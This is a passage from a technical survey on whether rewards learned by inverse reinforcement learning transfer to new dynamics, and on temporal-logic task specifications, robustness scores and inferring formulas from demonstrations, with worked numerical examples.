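Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, argue that the final reward from an adversarial method may suit the last policy but fail to train a new one, because the reward changes at every round and the policy takes only a small step on each version. Their method, f-IRL, aims for what they call a stationary reward, meaning that a policy trained on it from scratch reproduces the expert's behaviour.

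To get such a reward, f-IRL trains the agent's policy on the current reward, collects runs from it, and estimates the ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the agent's for each state. It then raises the reward along runs whose states the demonstrator visits more often than the agent does, lowers it along the others, and repeats. The method needs the demonstrator's states but not the actions. By design, its reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't need a separate shaping term like h.

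Ni and colleagues checked the learned rewards by training new policies on them in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, a policy trained on f-IRL's reward reached 102% of the expert's return, while one trained on AIRL's reward had a slightly negative return. In the transfer test on the damaged ant, f-IRL scored 141.1, only slightly more than AIRL's 130.3, and maximum entropy IRL with a state-only reward scored 145.5. These scores suggest that f-IRL's particular way of comparing visits is not what makes its reward transfer.

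In the ant comparison, the scores for AIRL and the true reward match the 2017 figures to the decimal, so they probably come from the earlier paper rather than new runs. The score listed for the copied GAIL policy, −29.9, is the 2017 figure for the maze, not the ant.

When used for plain imitation in the same paper, AIRL achieved at most 19% of the expert's return on any of four tasks. But such results depend heavily on the implementation. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, a software library of imitation algorithms, reports AIRL scores of 0.98 on the ant and 0.63 on Half-Cheetah over 10 runs, where a random agent scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

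### The choice of training algorithm

Ni and colleagues had replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and adds an explicit bonus for randomness to the policy's objective. Several other groups had done the same and also reported poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the replacement caused the poor transfer.

They assume that the demonstrator maximises ordinary return, while the learner trains with SAC and so maximises return plus the bonus. To explain the same behaviour, the learned reward then has to contain an extra term:

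γα E[log π\*(a′|s′)]

Here α is the weight of the bonus, π\* is the demonstrator's policy in the training environment, and a′ is the action taken in the next state s′. Because π\* depends on the dynamics, the learned reward is again entangled with them, even if it is a function of the state alone.

The extra term comes from the mismatch between the two objectives. The bonus alone does not produce it, since Fu and colleagues prove Theorem 5.1 for a demonstrator and a learner who both receive the bonus, and no extra term appears there. A learner with the wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses can therefore lose the guarantee even when the environment and the form of the reward are right.

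Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm without the built-in bonus, and then training the new policy with SAC, which explores more widely. They tested this combination on five pairs of environments, including more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the new policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards saved at several points late in training also worked, so the result did not depend on exactly when training stopped.

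If a reward learned by AIRL can come close to the true one when SAC trains the new policy, part of the shortfall in the ant's original 41% result may reflect how hard the learned reward was to train on, rather than a mistake about what the demonstrator wanted.

### One reward for each part of a task

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to tasks with several stages. It divides behaviour into options and learns a separate state-only reward for each. An option is a small policy that runs for a while before another takes over. In a maze with a row of lava, for example, one option might head for the gap and another for the goal.

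The paper proves that each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, but the constant can differ between options. These constants are harmless only if they are the same for every option. If one option's reward is too high by 1 per step and another's is correct, an agent retrained on both rewards has an incentive to stay in the first option too long.

The experiments don't show whether the learned rewards transfer, because no policy was retrained on them. Instead, the policy from the training environment was run unchanged in the new one, so the scores measure copied behaviour. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, oIRL with two options scored 122.6, and oIRL with four options scored 167.1. A policy trained on the true reward scored 335.4. In the lava maze, where the gap moved from the middle to the right-hand end, oIRL with four options scored 0.81 and AIRL scored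 0.64. Options may well make a policy more flexible.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Demonstrations of the same reward under different dynamics can also remove the ambiguity, if the dynamics differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a test by Rolland and colleagues (2022) for whether two environments are enough. It applies to rewards that may depend on both state and action. With n states, the condition is

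rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2n − 1

P⁰ and P¹ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, and E matches each state-action pair with its state. One demonstrator alone determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. The condition holds when the two demonstrators together determine the reward up to a constant. Knowing the reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to every dynamics in some region of possible dynamics, however small.

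In the door example, suppose the learner watches one demonstrator with the left door open and another with it blocked. This determines the reward for pushing the left door, but the reward for the right door can still be wrong. A reward of 9 for going right at S and −10 in R explains both demonstrators' behaviour, because the two cancel after discounting. If the right door later jams as well, each push on it earns 9, so the robot pushes forever for a discounted total of 90. Checking the rank condition would have revealed the problem, since it requires a rank of 5 and the example has only four state-action pairs. Also restricting the reward to depend only on the state removes the remaining error, because the reward at S then can't favour the right door.

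The rank condition also assumes that the learner knows both demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the number of demonstrations is limited, a learner can be unable to rule out a badly wrong reward even though the condition holds. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the demonstrator acts at random and every reward on states fits. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. This satisfies the rank condition, but the demonstrator's behaviour hardly changes, so even the true reward with its sign reversed fits both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly.

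In a third environment, an agent can stay in the rewarded state or leave it. With the paper's settings, the expert would leave about 34% of the time, while an agent trained on the reversed reward would leave about 64%.

Instead of a yes-or-no test, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two sets of dynamics are by using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. The spaces here are the sets of shaping changes that each environment leaves open. The first angle is always zero, because both environments leave a constant open. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size shows how clearly the two environments separate the candidate rewards. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then under any dynamics the new policy's loss is at most

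ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They also prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original, provided it explains that demonstrator well. The reward does not have to depend only on the state. This is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues about small changes, because that theorem needed enormous rewards on particular outcomes, while the new result limits the size of the rewards and does not let them depend on the outcome.

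The bounds give weak guarantees for practical use. With the usual kind of randomness bonus, the bound for two demonstrators includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is about 17 million for four actions and γ = 0.9. These are worst-case bounds, though, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be tightened.

Their experiment supports the general idea. They learned rewards from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one with wind towards the north and the other towards the east, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. They then tested the rewards with a south wind, and again with no wind but the actions reassigned. Stronger wind in training made the two environments more different, and the rewards transferred better. When the wind was weak, the two environments were nearly the same, and the second demonstrator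 added little.

ConTraIRL (Gui, Banerjee and Doshi, 2026) also learns from combinations of goals and dynamics. It uses one neural network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal. Training discourages the first network from encoding the goal and the second from encoding the dynamics, so that the method can infer a reward for a new pairing of the two. Gui, Banerjee and Doshi report better reward recovery than earlier transfer methods on simulated control tasks. However, ConTraIRL's transfer is few-shot, so it still needs a little data from each new pairing, while AIRL is meant to transfer its reward without new demonstrations.

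## Does a temporal formula state the same task in every environment?

AIRL's transfer guarantee assumes the demonstrator was maximising a reward that depends only on the state. Littman and colleagues argue that some ordinary tasks break this assumption. A designer may find a penalty that produces the right behaviour in one environment but no penalty that does so in the next, whereas a temporal formula for the same task would not need to change.

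### A penalty that stops working

Their example is a robot that has to reach a goal without touching a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. It makes a single choice at the start:

- Action a1 takes the robot through a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- Action a2 takes the robot to a harmless state with probability 1 − p, and from there to the goal. With probability p the robot slips into a different bad state and stays there forever.

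The robot should maximise its chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. Action a1 always fails and a2 succeeds with probability 1 − p, so a2 is better for every p below 1.

Now suppose the designer uses a reward instead, with +1 for reaching the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. Both routes reach the goal on the second step, when the +1 is worth 0.64. The expected returns are

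a1: 0.64 − 0.8r

a2: 0.64(1 − p) − pr(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

so the robot prefers a2 only if

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.19, it must exceed 3.04. Once p reaches 0.2, the left-hand side is zero or negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. At p = 0.3, the only solutions have r below −0.48, which means rewarding the robot for every step it spends in a bad state. Littman and colleagues mention this option in a footnote and expect it to cause other problems.

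The reward fails because it adds up visits to bad states, while the task depends only on whether the robot visits any. Action a1 makes one visit for certain and a2 risks an endless series of them, so a larger penalty scales both totals by the same factor. The limit of 0.2 on the chance of slipping is 1 minus the discount factor, so it falls as the robot gives more weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, no penalty works once the chance of slipping reaches 1%.

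This also matters for learned rewards. Suppose a learner watches demonstrations on a dry floor with p = 0.1 and infers a penalty of 0.2. The inferred reward explains the demonstrator's choice of a2, contains no shaping and does not depend on the action. On a wetter floor with p = 0.3, a robot retrained on this reward would choose a1, for a return of 0.48 against 0.21. The theorem about state-only rewards does not apply, because the demonstrator was not maximising such a reward.

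The formula "not bad until goal" leads to a2 at every p below 1. (One sentence in the paper gives the answer as a1, but this contradicts the paper's own definitions of the two actions.)

### A missing charger

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example in which the layout changes. In their grid of lava and charging tiles, without the water, they used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward from demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising this reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. They then removed one charging tile without changing the reward or discount factor. A safe path to another charger still existed, but the path with the highest return now went through lava.

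An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A charger is worth 10, a lava tile is worth −5, and the discount factor is 0.69 per step. The nearest charger is three steps away over clean tiles, so going there is worth 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.29 and the robot has no reason to touch lava. If that charger is removed, the robot can reach another one in three steps with lava on the second, or in seven steps by a clean route. The lava route is worth 3.29 − 5 × 0.69² ≈ 0.90 and the clean route is worth 10 × 0.69⁷ ≈ 0.74, so the robot walks through the lava. The penalty of 5 was large enough only when there was a short, clean route to a charger.

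Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues offer their grid as an illustration. It involves one learned reward, one change and a steep discount, so it does not show how often learned rewards fail this way. They note that a different discount factor could fix the problem, but someone would have to notice it and choose the new value, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

### Giving the reward a memory

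Both examples compare a formula with a reward that has no memory. If the robot on the slippery floor also keeps one bit recording whether it has touched a bad state, the designer can give a reward of +1 at the goal only when it hasn't. Action a1 then yields 0 and a2 yields 0.64(1 − p), so the robot makes the right choice for every p below 1, with no penalty to tune. This reward is Markov over pairs of environment state and memory bit, which is what a reward machine provides. The same bit would keep the robot out of the lava after the charger disappears.

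Littman and colleagues attribute their formula's success to this bit of memory, which they describe as a way to apply the penalty only once, on the first contact with a bad state. A single penalty would not be enough if the robot could still receive the goal reward afterwards, because the penalty would have to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), which rises from 0.34 at p = 0.3 to 7.2 at p = 0.9. Their actual construction works because touching a bad state ends the task as a failure, so the robot can no longer receive the goal reward.

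The slippery floor example is therefore an argument against rewards without memory. A learner could in principle infer a reward over the extended states, but it would need to know what to remember. Translating a formula into an automaton supplies the right memory.

The difference caused by discounting is harder to remove. As the earlier comparison of a slow safe route with a risky shortcut showed, an agent that earns a discounted 1 for completing the task may give up some probability of success to finish sooner. Raising the discount factor prevents this only if the safe route is short enough. At 0.99, a safe route of 20 steps is worth 0.82 and beats a two-step shortcut that works half the time, which is worth 0.49. But in a larger building where the safe route takes 100 steps, it is worth only 0.37, so the agent takes the shortcut.

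*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that, when the dynamics are unknown, no translation of "eventually reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even nearly optimal ones.

Many methods instead approximate the formula increasingly closely. One scheme, which Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build on in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, chooses a small number c and gives a reward of c whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. It discounts the future by 1 − c in accepting states and by 1 − c² elsewhere. With c = 0.1, a run that stays in accepting states has a return of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, and a run that first takes 100 steps to reach them has a return of 0.37. With c = 0.01, the return after the same delay is 0.99. As c shrinks, the expected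 return gets closer to the probability of satisfying the formula, but for any fixed c, the scheme can still favor the wrong choice in a large enough environment. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several methods of this type and points out that they match the original formula only in a limit that no implementation reaches.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a product MDP with adjustable rewards and discounting, because earlier reward schemes for linear temporal logic encouraged too little exploration.

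### When a tiny change in the dynamics matters

Some formulas are fragile in a way that discounted rewards are not. Littman and colleagues consider a robot that starts in a good state and must satisfy the formula "always good". Each of its two actions keeps it in the good state with some probability per step, and leaving that state permanently violates the formula. The table compares the probability of satisfying the formula with the return from a reward of 1 per step in the good state, with a discount factor of 0.9.

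| Chance of staying good per step (a1, a2) | Probability of "always good" (a1, a2) | Discounted return (a1, a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9999 | 1, 0 | 10, 9.99 |
| 0.9999, 1 | 0, 1 | 9.99, 10 |
| 0.9999, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 9.99, 1.82 |

Under the formula, a change of one in ten thousand switches which action is best and makes the old one worthless, but it hardly changes the discounted return. In the last row, a1 keeps the robot safe for thousands of steps on average and a2 for about two, but both are certain to fail eventually, so they are equally bad under the formula.

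With discounted rewards, a planner that has a sufficiently accurate model of the environment always finds a nearly optimal policy. Littman and colleagues show that this guarantee does not hold for temporal logic. "Always good" means the same thing in every environment, but a robot that has estimated the new dynamics to four decimal places may still pick an action that is certain to fail.

### Operators that expire

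Littman and colleagues proposed geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) to fix this. Its operators have the usual meanings, except that each one expires with a fixed probability μ at every step. "Always good" succeeds if the robot is still in the good state when the operator expires. "Eventually goal" fails if the operator expires before the robot reaches the goal.

With expiry, the robot can satisfy "always good" without staying in the good state forever. If it leaves that state with probability ε per step, its chance of success is roughly μ/(μ + ε). For μ = 0.1, this is 1 when ε is 0, about 0.999 when ε is 0.0001, and about 0.17 when ε is 0.5. Small errors in the estimated dynamics now have small effects, and a fairly safe action has a higher chance of success than a dangerous one.

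Littman and colleagues tested the logic on grids of 25 cells where a move sometimes goes in the wrong direction. The formula required the robot to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then to go on to a green cell. In a layout with a partial blue wall between red and green, the robot following the optimal policy went around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ended once it reached red. The formula needed little extra memory, since the combined MDP had 98 states.

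GLTL also handles the slippery floor correctly, since a1 still has no chance of success. But expiry acts much like discounting. With μ = 0.1, the robot prefers the risky two-step shortcut to the safe 20-step route. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that GLTL policies tend to favour quick satisfaction. A value of μ that suits a small flat can produce reckless behaviour in a large house, so someone has to reconsider μ when the environment's scale changes.

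### What an agent can learn by trial and error

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out how far the problem extends, using a standard criterion called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). A learner meets this criterion if it produces a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the environment and the required accuracy and confidence.

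They proved that a learner can meet this criterion for a formula in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Good for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually charger", "always not lava" and "not lava until charger" are not.

The proof rests on a pair of mirror-image environments. Imagine a robot in a room with two levers. Each pull of the correct lever opens the way to a charger with probability p, each pull of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always pulls the correct lever reaches the charger with certainty. Until something opens, however, the robot can't tell which lever is which. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

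N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. For 90% confidence this comes to 16 pulls at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million at one in a million. The robot does not know p, so no number of pulls fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples required rose steeply as p fell.

Discounted rewards avoid the difficulty only by giving distant success almost no value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.001, always pulling the correct lever is worth about 0.009 and always pulling the wrong one is worth 0, so either lever satisfies a guarantee of coming within 0.01 of the optimum. That guarantee isn't much use to someone who wants the robot to reach the charger eventually.

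One remedy is to add a deadline. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to settle whether it holds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider only specifications of this kind. But the deadline, like μ in GLTL, depends on the original environment. In a building where the charger is 150 steps away, the formula cannot be satisfied.

Another remedy is to give the agent the smallest nonzero transition probability, or a lower bound on it, which makes algorithms with PAC guarantees possible. Palasamudram and colleagues present an algorithm that doesn't need this knowledge. It works in stages, guessing at stage k that the smallest probability is 1/2ᵏ and tightening its accuracy and confidence requirements each time. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the required accuracy is finer than the gap between the best policies and the next best.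 With probability 1, every policy from some stage onward is optimal. But the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage, so the result can't be used to predict when a robot in a new house will be reliable.

Checking a finished policy has the same problem. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to prove that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1. The proof assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal. Since the number can't fall forever, the robot must arrive. The paper proves that without further information about the environment, no number of samples based only on the environment's size and the desired confidence is enough to find or check such a proof. A known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities makes it possible to find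 one, but a new environment may need a different bound.

These results concern agents that learn the dynamics from samples. If engineers have an exact model of the new environment, a planner can directly compute the probability of satisfying a formula.

### When the new environment makes the task impossible

Suppose the robot's new building has only one charger, and lava surrounds it. Every policy satisfies "not lava until charger" with probability 0, so every policy is optimal, including waiting in a corner, crossing the lava to charge, and entering the lava without charging. An agent trained on the automaton's reward receives 0 whatever it does, so it doesn't learn to prefer the sensible options.

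A numerical reward still ranks these behaviours. If the robot gets 1 for reaching a charger and −10 for entering lava, it stays out of the lava. This may not be what the demonstrator would have wanted, because demonstrations in a building with an accessible charger may never have shown how the demonstrator would weigh a flat battery against lava damage to the robot.

A planner with a model of the building can detect that the task is impossible there, because it computes a maximum probability of 0 for satisfying the formula, and it can then alert someone. An agent that learns by trial and error sees only a long series of failures, so it can't tell whether success is impossible or just rare.

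Yes-or-no formulas also have trouble with goals that are a matter of degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that such formulas cannot express "run as fast as possible", but suggest replacing it with "win the race". If the runner risks losing at every step, it maximises its chances of winning by running as fast as it can. On an empty track, however, it can also win by walking, so whether the replacement works depends on the environment.

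### Scoring how nearly a run satisfies the formula

Graded satisfaction replaces the yes or no with a number. The best-known version is the robustness score of signal temporal logic, whose basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the robot is at least 0.5 metres from lava". A basic statement's score is the margin by which it holds, and is negative if the statement is violated. The score of an "and" formula is the lowest score of its parts. The score of an "always" formula is the lowest over time, and that of an "eventually" formula is the highest over time.

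Suppose the task is "always at least 0.5 metres from lava, and eventually within 0.2 metres of the charger", and that in the building with the surrounded charger, the robot can't get closer than 1 metre to the charger without coming within 0.5 metres of the lava.

| Behaviour | Lava score | Charger score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 3 metres from the charger | 2.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Stop 1 metre from the charger | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
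| Cross the lava to the charger | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The scores distinguish between failures, and approaching the charger scores higher than staying far away. But crossing the lava scores highest, because standing in it violates the first requirement by only half a metre. If the designer measured the distance to lava in centimetres, crossing would score −50 and the robot would stop at the edge. The choice of units therefore determines how much each requirement counts against the other, much as the sizes of the penalties do in a reward function.

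Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use grades between 0 and 1 instead, mainly to give agents more frequent feedback during training. Their software compiles a formula into a monitor that gives a reward at every step, based on how well the run so far satisfies the formula. But if a run violates a formula that the software classifies as a safety requirement, the monitor gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, whatever else the robot achieves. In the surrounded-charger example, such a rule would stop the robot from accepting contact with lava in exchange for a full battery.

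Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors on 12 simulated tasks, using a separate measure of task completion from 0 to 100%. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, average completion was 94.8% with grades and 4.8% without. On Pendulum it was 72.1% with grades and 45.0% without. The benefit nearly disappeared on several grid tasks, and on Frozen Lake the yes-or-no monitor did better, with 62.2% against 59.0%. They explain that distance-based grades ignore obstacles, so they can draw an agent towards a goal on the far side of a wall. A grade that works in an open room may mislead a robot in the same way after someone adds a wall. These experiments did not measure transfer, however, because they trained and tested each agent in the same environment.

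Bozkurt and colleagues warn that maximising expected robustness, which averages the scores over runs, can also favour a policy that does very well on a few runs and often violates the formula. For example, a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1. A policy that succeeds by 1.5 on 40% of runs and fails by 0.5 on the other 60% has a higher expected score of 0.3.

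Robustness also depends on the whole run, so an agent that trains on it needs to remember the past. Bozkurt and colleagues instead turn the formula into a reward machine with clocks and aim for a high probability of satisfying it. The machine treats each measurement as slightly noisy, so margins affect the reward only indirectly, and a run that barely meets a requirement earns less than one that meets it comfortably.

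Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on five simulated control tasks where an agent had to visit two target regions in order and stay within safe limits. A harder version also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target. On the easier version, agents trained with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%. Agents trained on robustness scores, with up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network as memory, did worse in every environment except one robot-arm task, where they were competitive. They fell much further behind on the harder version. The researchers could use the same formulas in all five environments only after choosing which position to measure in each one and rescaling it to fit the formulas' thresholds.

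## Can demonstrations from one environment yield the wrong formula?

A formula such as "not lava until charger" contains no transition probabilities, so it does not need to change when the dynamics do. But a learner that infers a formula from demonstrations has to choose among many that fit, and the training environment can influence its choice. If a wall kept every demonstrator out of one corner of a room, the learner may infer a formula that forbids the corner. Reward learning has a similar problem, since many reward functions fit the behaviour seen in a single environment.

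### Scoring a formula against random actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues adapt the maximum entropy model to formulas by rewarding a run only if it satisfies the formula. Let p be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate formula, and q the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy it in the same environment. The model multiplies each run's probability under random actions by p/q if the run satisfies the formula, or by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it violates it. The modeled demonstrator then satisfies the formula with probability p, and the model includes no other assumptions about their preferences.

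For N demonstrations, the logarithm of their joint probability is N times the following score, plus a term that is the same for every formula:

score = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the information gain over random actions. It is zero when the demonstrators satisfy the formula as often as a random agent would, and it grows as the two rates move apart. A formula and its negation get the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also require the demonstrators to do at least as well as chance. They treat all candidates as equally likely beforehand, so they choose the one with the highest score. When every demonstration satisfies the formula, p is 1 and the score is −ln q.

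The dynamics affect a formula's score through q. A formula that is hard to satisfy by chance in one building may be easy to satisfy by chance in another, so its score can change even though its meaning does not. The logical relations between formulas do not depend on the dynamics. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a learner can therefore reuse its diagram of which candidates imply which others, as long as the propositions are unchanged.

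When outcomes are random, this model treats good luck as something the demonstrator can choose. Maximum causal entropy fixes this problem for rewards, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts the fix to formulas. Its algorithm still needs a model of the training environment, but encodes it compactly enough that the running time grows polynomially with the length of a run instead of exponentially.

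### How a wall becomes a rule

Suppose a robot has ten moves to reach a goal in a small room. A wall with a gap separates one corner from the direct route. The demonstrators don't mind the corner, but it is a detour, so none of them goes there. A random agent reaches the goal in 20% of its runs, and a quarter of those successful runs pass through the corner.

| Candidate formula | Random rate in training | Score | Best chance of success if the only route later runs through the corner |
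|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually goal | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| Eventually goal and never the corner | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0 |

The inference method selects the stricter formula, which forbids entering the corner, even though the wall alone explains why the demonstrators stayed out of it. If somebody then moves a bookcase so that the only open route runs through the corner, the robot cannot satisfy its formula.

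More demonstrations from the same room make the learner more confident in the wrong formula. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the stricter formula by 0.20/0.15, or 4/3. After five demonstrations the odds are about 4 to 1, and after 20 they are about 315 to 1.

Runs that pass through the corner can correct the error, but one may not be enough. If one run in five does so, the stricter formula's score falls to 1.05 and the learner selects "eventually goal". If only one run in 20 does, the stricter formula still scores slightly higher, 1.612 against 1.609, because the learner treats the exception as a failed attempt.

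Sealing off the corner completely would make the two random rates equal, so the scores would tie. The search algorithm would still return a formula with the ban, because it starts from the strictest candidates and skips any formula that is implied by a stricter one and satisfied by no more demonstrations.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example. If each formula in a series implies the next, and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the strictest formula scores highest because it accepts the fewest runs, so a random agent is least likely to satisfy it by chance. They use this theorem to speed up the search, but it also means that adding a condition every demonstrator happened to meet never lowers a formula's score.

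### Limiting the candidates

The strictest formula that fits five demonstrations is "the run is one of these five". If the robot has four actions and they always work, a random agent produces one of those runs about once in 210,000 attempts, so this formula scores about 12.3. A learner that chose it could only copy the demonstrations. The main safeguard is to exclude such formulas from the candidates.

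Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched 930 candidate formulas. Each combined a task the robot already knew, reaching a charger without touching lava, with one extra rule about the four tile colours. From five demonstrations, the search took about 95 seconds to find the intended extra rule, that a wet robot must dry off before charging. It had to compute the random rate for only 172 candidates.

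No candidate formula mentions a position, so this learner could not have inferred a rule against stepping on a corner. But the grammar does generate "never step on brown", and the learner could have inferred that rule from a demonstrator who never gets wet and so has no reason to step on a brown drying tile. The designer decides part of what will transfer by choosing the vocabulary.

### Simplicity as a counterweight

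Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also compare the demonstrator with a random agent, but they measure how badly each violates a formula. A run's violation cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. A robot that keeps a room clean 90% of the time therefore has a lower violation cost for "always clean" than one that never cleans.

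Kasenberg and Scheutz search for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than the random agent does. They keep every formula that no other candidate beats on both counts. A ban on the corner would make a formula longer, but the formula could stay on the list if the ban helped it explain the demonstrations better. They leave the final choice to the system's designer.

One of Kasenberg and Scheutz's two experiments shows why a learner may need to know an environment's dynamics to understand a demonstration. An agent wants to be in a good state, but its "try" action succeeds only 1% of the time. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it tried at every step and succeeded once. They ran a genetic search over formulas 20 times. When the search considered only the states visited, "always good" made the final list in 2 runs, and in the other 18 the only formula to do so consistently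 was one that no behavior can satisfy. When the search also considered the actions, "always good" made the list in all 20 runs. A learner can infer the agent's goal from these actions only if it knows that "try" is the only action that can succeed.

The other experiment involved a vacuum robot with a small battery. The intended formula required it to vacuum at every step until the room was clean. The environment was deterministic, so the three demonstrations were identical: the robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again, leaving one unit of dirt. In all 20 runs, the search returned "always clean" and "always eventually clean" instead of the intended formula.

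Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formulas may be better descriptions because they are simpler and produce the same behaviour. The behaviour is the same in the training environment, but it could differ in a home where a second robot does the cleaning. There, "always eventually clean" would let the first robot stay on its charger, while the intended formula would require it to help. Three copies of the same run can't show which formula the owner wants. The method is also slow, taking about nine hours on average for this 77-state environment when it considered the actions.

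### Rewarding strictness without a model of the environment

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, do not use random rates. They limit the candidate formulas to combinations of three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. The learner starts with a prior probability for each combination and updates it using the demonstrations, keeping a distribution over many formulas.

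Shah and colleagues use a substitute for the true likelihood that doesn't require knowing the dynamics. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas that differ only by one extra clause, the formula with that clause counts as twice as likely to have produced it. In effect, the learner assumes that a run has a 50% chance of satisfying any clause by luck.

This makes the corner problem worse. Suppose "not in the corner" is one of the conditions that might always have to hold. With the paper's settings, the prior includes each such condition with probability 0.8, so the odds in favour of it are 4 to 1 before any demonstrations. Five demonstrations that avoid the corner raise the odds to 128 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 under the information-gain score. The odds would rise just as much if the corner were sealed off and nobody could enter it. The result still depends on the environment, even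 though the calculation leaves out the dynamics, because the demonstrations come from that environment.

Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that does not reward extra clauses. It favoured simple formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied but that captured little of the task. A learner that sees only successes needs some preference for stricter formulas, because otherwise a formula that accepts every run fits perfectly. However, this preference can also make the learner treat a coincidence in the demonstrations as a requirement of the task.

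Such a coincidence occurred when people set a real dinner table. An extended version of the work, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), describes 71 demonstrations in which six people set out up to eight pieces without touching a centrepiece. The true rules required the large plate to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With one of the two priors tested, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, an order that only four of the 71 demonstrations had broken. With the other prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

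Shah and colleagues say that extra orderings restrict the task more than necessary but do not cause incorrect behaviour. This holds as long as the robot can follow those orderings. If the formula requires the robot to place the fork before the spoon, and the fork is still in the dishwasher, the robot has to leave the spoon off the table too.

Formulas with numerical thresholds can similarly pick up coincidences. Some methods for signal temporal logic choose thresholds that the demonstrations only just meet. If no demonstrator came closer than 1.3 metres to the lava, such a method might infer "always at least 1.3 metres from lava" and rule out any route in the next building that passes closer. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) questions whether a tight fit is the best criterion when demonstrators are heading for a goal.

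### Demonstrations from several layouts

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations where the coincidence does not hold. Suppose the learner also gets demonstrations from a second room, where the only route to the goal runs through the corner and a random agent reaches the goal 10% of the time. Each of these demonstrations adds 2.30 to the total score of "eventually goal" and nothing to that of the stricter formula, which no run in that room can satisfy. In the first room, the stricter formula gained only 0.29 per demonstration, so one demonstration in the second room offsets about eight in the first.

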